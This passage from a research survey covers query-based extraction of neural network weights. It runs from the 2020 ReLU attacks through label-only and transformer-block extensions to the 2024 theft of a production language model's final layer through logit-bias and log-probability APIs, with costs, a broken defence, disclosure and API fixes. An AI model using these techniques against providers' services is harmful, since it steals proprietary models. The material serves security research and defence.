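| 64 | 50,000 | 2^19.2 | 100% | 92.69% | 99.79% |
| 128 | 100,000 | 2^20.2 | 99.98% | 80.69% | 99.76% |

The largest attack took about 1.2 million queries, and each attack took about 12 queries per parameter. In theory, the number of queries grows in proportion to dh, the number of first-layer weights, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor without other information. The 2019 version of the paper gives the price of Google's image-recognition API as $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the largest attack would cost about $1,800, which is a lot for a digit classifier.

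On CIFAR-10, the copies gave the same label as the victim on every test input when the victim had up to 64 neurons, and on more than 99% of test inputs when it had 128 or 512. The victims' accuracies were only 29.2% to 45.9%, so the copies reproduced many mistakes. Copies made by training had agreed with their victims far less often.

The attack has a weakness that shows up on the noisy images but not on the test images. It misestimates about one gradient in 10,000, which makes a weight noticeably wrong. A network with 128 neurons has about 100,000 first-layer weights, so around ten of them will be wrong. The attacker calculates each neuron's bias from its weights, so a wrong weight also makes the bias wrong. This moves the point at which the neuron switches on for every input, and the least-squares step then fits the output layer to the wrong hidden values.

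Jagielski and colleagues repaired this by combining direct recovery with training. Training alone has too many free parameters to find an equivalent network, so they fixed many of them at the recovered values and learned the rest. For the network with 128 neurons, agreement on the noisy images rose from 80.69% to 99.76%, and agreement on the test images reached 100%. With 512 neurons, agreement on the test images was still above 99%.

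They also tried the copies in a reconnaissance attack. They made adversarial examples on each copy, changing pixels by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Fidelity matters most when changes are this small. Every example that fooled the copy also fooled the victim.

### How equivalent are the copies?

Carlini and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original attack, proposed a graded definition of functional equivalence. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

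Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S.

Here ε is the largest difference allowed, and δ is the share of inputs on which the difference may exceed ε. Exact equivalence is (0, 0), and (ε, 0) limits the difference to ε on every input in S.

They then measured the 2020 attack against their own, which also extends to deeper networks. The victims had 784 inputs and a single output.

| Hidden neurons | Attack | Queries | Largest error in a billion random inputs | Upper bound on the error for any input | Largest error in a weight |
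|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 2^3.2 | 2^4.5 | 2^−1.7 |
| 32 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^19.2 | 2^−28.8 | 2^−27.4 | 2^−30.2 |
| 128 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 2^4.8 | 2^5.1 | 2^−1.8 |
| 128 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^21.5 | 2^−26.4 | 2^−24.7 | 2^−29.4 |

For the 32-neuron network, the output of the older attack's copy was off by about 9 on at least one sampled input, and its worst-case error is between that and 23. The newer attack's error was at most about 6 billionths. By this measure, the older attack did not produce equivalent networks at these sizes.

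Yet Jagielski and colleagues had reported an average error of 0.0000009 in the first-layer weights, and near-perfect agreement on labels. The discrepancy arises partly because averaging obscures large individual errors. The largest weight error in the 32-neuron copy was about 0.3, and one such error among 25,000 weights adds only 0.000012 to the average. It can still cause a large error in the neuron's bias. If the neuron's critical point has a value of 30 in the affected coordinate, the bias will be off by about 9.

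Comparing labels hides errors in a different way, because a label depends only on which logit is highest. If the victim's top two logits are 15 and 4 and the copy's are 11 and 8, both logits are off by 4 but the label is the same. Carlini and colleagues measured networks with one output, which have no labels to compare, so the two sets of figures describe similar but not identical victims.

The choice of inputs also matters. Carlini and colleagues describe S as all inputs with values from 0 to 1 in one place, and as all inputs of length less than 784 in another. No MNIST image is longer than 28, so almost all inputs in the second set are far outside the range of real images, where a small error in a weight can cause a large error in the output. The attack does well on the inputs most users would send, but an attacker who wants to know how the victim behaves on other inputs needs the more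 precise method.

Much of the newer attack's precision comes from a second pass. It uses the first estimate of a neuron to predict where more of its critical points are, finds their true positions with new queries, and solves for the weights again. This reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better. The newer attack used about 2 to 2.5 times as many queries, which seems a modest increase for the gain in precision.

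### Networks that resist extraction

No attack can copy every network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues proved this with a group of three neurons that responds only when a feature x is between a and b:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2·ReLU(x − (a + b)/2)

This is a small triangular bump, and it is zero everywhere else. Take k features, give each its own bump scaled to a height of 1, add the bumps together, subtract k − 1, and apply one more ReLU. The output is now zero unless all k features are in their intervals at once. (The published proof divides T by b − a, which gives a height of only ½. Dividing by half of b − a fixes it.)

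If each interval is one of 256 equal slices, like the brightness levels of a pixel, the network's output could be nonzero in any one of 256^k boxes. A query that returns zero rules out at most one of them. With k = 4, recovering a network with 12 hidden neurons can take 256⁴ queries, or about 4.3 billion.

The extra ReLU at the end puts this network slightly outside the class the attack targets. But *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) points out that a single bump is enough to cause problems within the class. A search that compares slopes at the ends and middle of a line will find zero at all three unless it happens to land on the bump, so it can't tell which half to search. The number of queries needed to find the bump grows in inverse proportion to its width.

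Trained networks avoid this problem because the bump needs three neurons whose weight vectors point in the same direction and whose outgoing weights cancel exactly. The attack assumes that the weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out such a bump, and the trained networks in the experiments met this assumption. It fails when the hidden layer is wider than the input, because the weight vectors must then be linearly dependent. Chen and colleagues removed the assumption by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm copies any two-layer network in polynomial time, but it guarantees only a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs, so the copy can leave out a bump too narrow to affect the average.

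A second theorem shows that a copy is hard to check. Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known, so an efficient general method would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the network takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, uses the three numbers as weights, and has a narrow bump in its output where the weighted sum is 11. The input (1, 0, 1) gives a nonzero output because 3 + 8 = 11. If the target were 10, the network would always return zero, because no combination of the numbers adds up to 10. Checking whether such a network is equivalent to one that always returns zero therefore solves the subset sum problem.

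This is why Carlini and colleagues give upper bounds for the worst case. They match the neurons of the two networks, rescale them, and calculate how much the remaining differences in the weights could change the output. The matching sometimes failed even for networks whose outputs differed by no more than 2^−45 on a billion random inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can stop the attack without a specially built network, by perturbing the scores, withholding some of them, or returning only the label. Rounding is a simple way to perturb them. In the worked example, a step of 0.0001 from the critical point raises the output from 1 to 1.0006, and an API that rounds to two decimal places would return 1.00 both times. A larger step would change the rounded output, but in a network with many neurons it might cross another bend.

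## From two-layer networks to one layer of a production language model

The 2020 attack needed a single narrow hidden layer, a known architecture, ReLU neurons and 64-bit logits. Later researchers dropped these conditions one or two at a time, mostly on small networks.

Carlini and colleagues began by extending the attack to deeper networks. An attacker who knows the first layer can calculate its output for any input, then attack the second layer as though it were the first, and so on through the network. Finding the signs of the weights took the most computation, because in most deeper networks the attacker had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2^n combinations for n neurons.

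Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found a much faster way to recover the signs. At a neuron's critical point, they nudged the input in the direction that affects that neuron most, then in the opposite direction, and inferred that the neuron was on in whichever direction changed the output more. They recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but took the weights' absolute values as given. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* reports that when both steps were run together, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time, and the bottleneck was finding the weights.

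In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) traced this bottleneck to two causes. A critical point gives no information about the weights on connections from neurons that are off at that point, and bends from deeper layers can be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. After addressing both, they copied networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. In one trained on CIFAR-10, they recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing weights affected it on about a quarter of the input space. On the other 73%, the relative error was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

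### Working from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can find where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where it meets a neuron's critical points. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) followed the boundary from bend to bend and worked out the weights from its shape. They claimed that the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network, and reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers.

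*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenged the claim that hard-label extraction is polynomial. Some neurons in trained networks are on for almost every input, so the attacker finds no bend from them, but their weights still affect every later layer. The number of queries needed to find an input that switches such a neuron off can grow exponentially with depth. The paper proposes inferring the missing weights from bends in the next layer.

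The same three researchers later noted that the 2024 tests of sign recovery on trained networks had used the victim's internal states, which a real attacker can't see. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), they copied trained networks from labels alone. The victims had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies matched their labels on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs.

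Extracting a network with four hidden layers and about 14,000 parameters took 5 billion queries, or roughly 400,000 per parameter, compared with about 12 per parameter in the 2020 attack. Those queries would cost about $8 million at Google's 2019 price for image recognition. Extracting a network with six hidden layers took more than 100 billion queries. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up a slow computing step by several orders of magnitude and extending label-only extraction to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

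### Unknown architectures and transformer blocks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the number and width of a network's layers along with its weights. They guess a layer's width, run part of the attack and look for signs that the guess was wrong. For example, if the guess is three neurons too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in three zeros.

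Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to extract because they often use smooth activation functions, which have no bends. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) instead measures curvature, which is how the slope changes from place to place. Each hidden neuron contributes to the curvature along its own weight vector, so enough measurements reveal the directions of those vectors. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) handles the gated blocks common in language models, where each hidden unit multiplies two learned quantities. In high-precision tests on blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, its median error was below 1%.

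The table gives the largest victims in these experiments, counting only attacks that recovered both weights and signs without looking inside the victim.

| Condition dropped | Work | Largest victim | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Carlini and colleagues (2020) | two hidden layers, 4,020 parameters | raw outputs |
| Shallow network | Liu and colleagues | eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | raw outputs |
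| Visible scores | Ito and colleagues (2026) | six hidden layers of 16 neurons | labels |
| Known architecture | Shen and colleagues | two hidden layers of 64 neurons | raw outputs |
| ReLU neurons | Hasan and Vassilev | one block of a small image transformer | the block's raw outputs |
| Ungated neurons | Shi and Fu | one block of a language model | the block's raw outputs |

The last two attacks assume that the attacker can feed chosen numbers directly into a block and read its output, but a chatbot user can do neither. Shi and Fu describe recovering an internal block's responses from a model's final outputs as an unsolved problem.

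### Defences against weight recovery

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that Noman and colleagues tested output rounding as a defence but still recovered models by measuring slopes over longer intervals. Hasan and Vassilev also overcame much of the effect of rounding and added noise by changing their step size.

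TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu proposed in 2025, changes the model instead of its outputs. It adds a penalty during training,

λ · Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ|²

which pulls the weight vectors of selected pairs of neurons together. The hope was that paired neurons would switch on and off at the same time, so that an attacker would measure a mixture of the two.

Wu and colleagues showed that neurons with similar weights can still switch at different points. The defence had worked because the attack software grouped measurements when enough of their coordinates matched, and so attributed measurements from different neurons to the same one. Wu and colleagues changed the software to compare all the coordinates available for both measurements. On six protected networks, this raised the share of first-layer weight vectors recovered, up to sign, from 0% to 100%.

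### Starting from the last layer

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, including Jagielski and Tramèr, recovered part of a commercial language model through its public API. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* explains why the earlier methods would fail there. The input is a string of tokens, which an attacker can't change by a small amount. The network contains attention and other components that the ReLU attacks can't handle, and it is orders of magnitude larger than any network those attacks had copied. The API also returns numbers with limited precision.

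They therefore worked backwards from the output. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, and its embedding projection layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

where p is the prompt and g(p) is the hidden state. The number h is the model's width. No nonlinear step separates W from the logits, and the attacker doesn't need to control the hidden state, only to collect logits for many different prompts.

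"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" takes its terms from the 2020 taxonomy and classes its attack as a fidelity attack, but it defines fidelity as matching the victim on all inputs, which Jagielski and colleagues had called functional equivalence. Neither term fits the result well. A single layer can't produce a response to a prompt by itself, so neither its task accuracy nor its agreement with the victim can be measured. The attack succeeds if it recovers that layer's weights accurately.

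### Why the logits reveal the width

A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The table shows W (one row per token) and the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Hidden state (1, 2) | Hidden state (3, 1) | Hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

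The attacker sees only the last three columns. Each has four numbers, but the third of these columns is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a column that is a combination of the first two, because every hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at two, the width of the model, however many prompts the attacker sends.

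A real model works the same way on a larger scale. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its logit vectors span at most 4,096 independent directions.

Rounding errors make it hard to read the rank of a real table of logits directly. The attacker uses singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how far the data extend along each. The sizes fall sharply where only rounding error remains. For five of six open models, this method gave the width to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

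The same data also give the layer itself, with one ambiguity. In the toy model, the attacker can take the first two columns of logits as a stand-in for W:

W̃ = W · G, where G has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1)

The columns of G are the first two hidden states, which the attacker doesn't know. Any other invertible G would fit equally well, since a model with the matrix W · G and hidden states multiplied by G⁻¹ produces the same logits.

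This leaves much more ambiguity than in a ReLU layer, where outputs fix each neuron's weights up to order and scale. Here G can mix all the hidden dimensions. For LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G has about 17 million. Carlini and colleagues show that the number of unknowns can in theory be cut by about half, but they have no efficient way to do this. They also prove that nobody can determine W exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output.

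### How the APIs exposed the logits

No production API known to the researchers returned a full list of logits, but two common features together gave almost the same information. One returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely next tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a model from using certain words.

An attacker could add a known bias to different tokens in turn to bring each into the visible list, then subtract the bias. Comparing every token with the same reference token removed the constant that softmax hides. The rank argument still holds after this step. If token A is the reference in the toy model, the three columns become (0, 1, 2, −1), (0, −2, 1, 2) and (0, −3, −1, 3), and the third is still the second minus the first.

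Finding the width is cheaper than recovering the layer because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens per prompt, not for the whole vocabulary. The researchers attacked five OpenAI models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
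| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers chose not to extract the full layers of the last three models. For ada and babbage, they chose the G that made the recovered weights best match the real ones, which left root-mean-square errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. In their tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02.

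### Disclosure and changes to the APIs

The researchers obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights and deleted the data afterwards. They warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before publication to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The paper suggests several such changes. A provider can refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It can replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, though this rules out some legitimate uses. It can also disguise the width by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide this way.

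Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not be enough. An attacker who can still set biases can adjust a token's score until the model outputs it, then infer the original logit from the size of the adjustment.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that scores for the top few tokens can also reveal details of an input that the user's question didn't ask about, and that real APIs still expose enough scores to make this possible. The finding concerns private information in the input, not the model's weights.

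### A leak that can also identify a model

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. Carlini and colleagues confirmed their own figure with OpenAI but did not publish it, so the two papers together don't settle whether 4,096 is correct.

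Finlayson and colleagues had an extra difficulty with OpenAI's API, which returned slightly different probabilities when they repeated a request. They suspected that copies of the model were running on different hardware. To work around this, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between them to tell which version of the output each response came from.

Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as useful to customers. The set of logit vectors a model can produce works as a signature. The toy model cannot produce (1, 2, 3, 1), for instance, because the first two logits fix the hidden state at (1, 2), so the last logit must be 0. A customer who knows a model's signature can check whether an API is serving that model or whether the provider has changed it without notice. Finlayson and colleagues therefore hoped that providers would leave the access open, whereas Carlini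 and colleagues concentrated on closing it.

### How far the attack reaches

Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond one layer. Knowing W̃ helps a little, because an attacker can use it to convert logits back into hidden states, though in different coordinates from the model's own. In the toy model, the logits (2, −1, 1, 5) give (−1, 1) instead of the true state (2, −1). But these hidden states reveal only the output of the rest of the network. The attacks on isolated transformer blocks also require control over the block's inputs, and many nonlinear layers separate the prompt from the last block.

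Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, which might help determine G. Most choices of G would give values that the storage format doesn't allow, so ruling them out could in principle leave only the true matrix. Doing this is NP-hard in general, although particular cases may be easier.

The researchers saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the layer. The layer's width roughly indicates a model's total size, and its weights might help with other attacks, a possibility they left for future work. They also left open whether weight recovery threatens providers more than distillation does.
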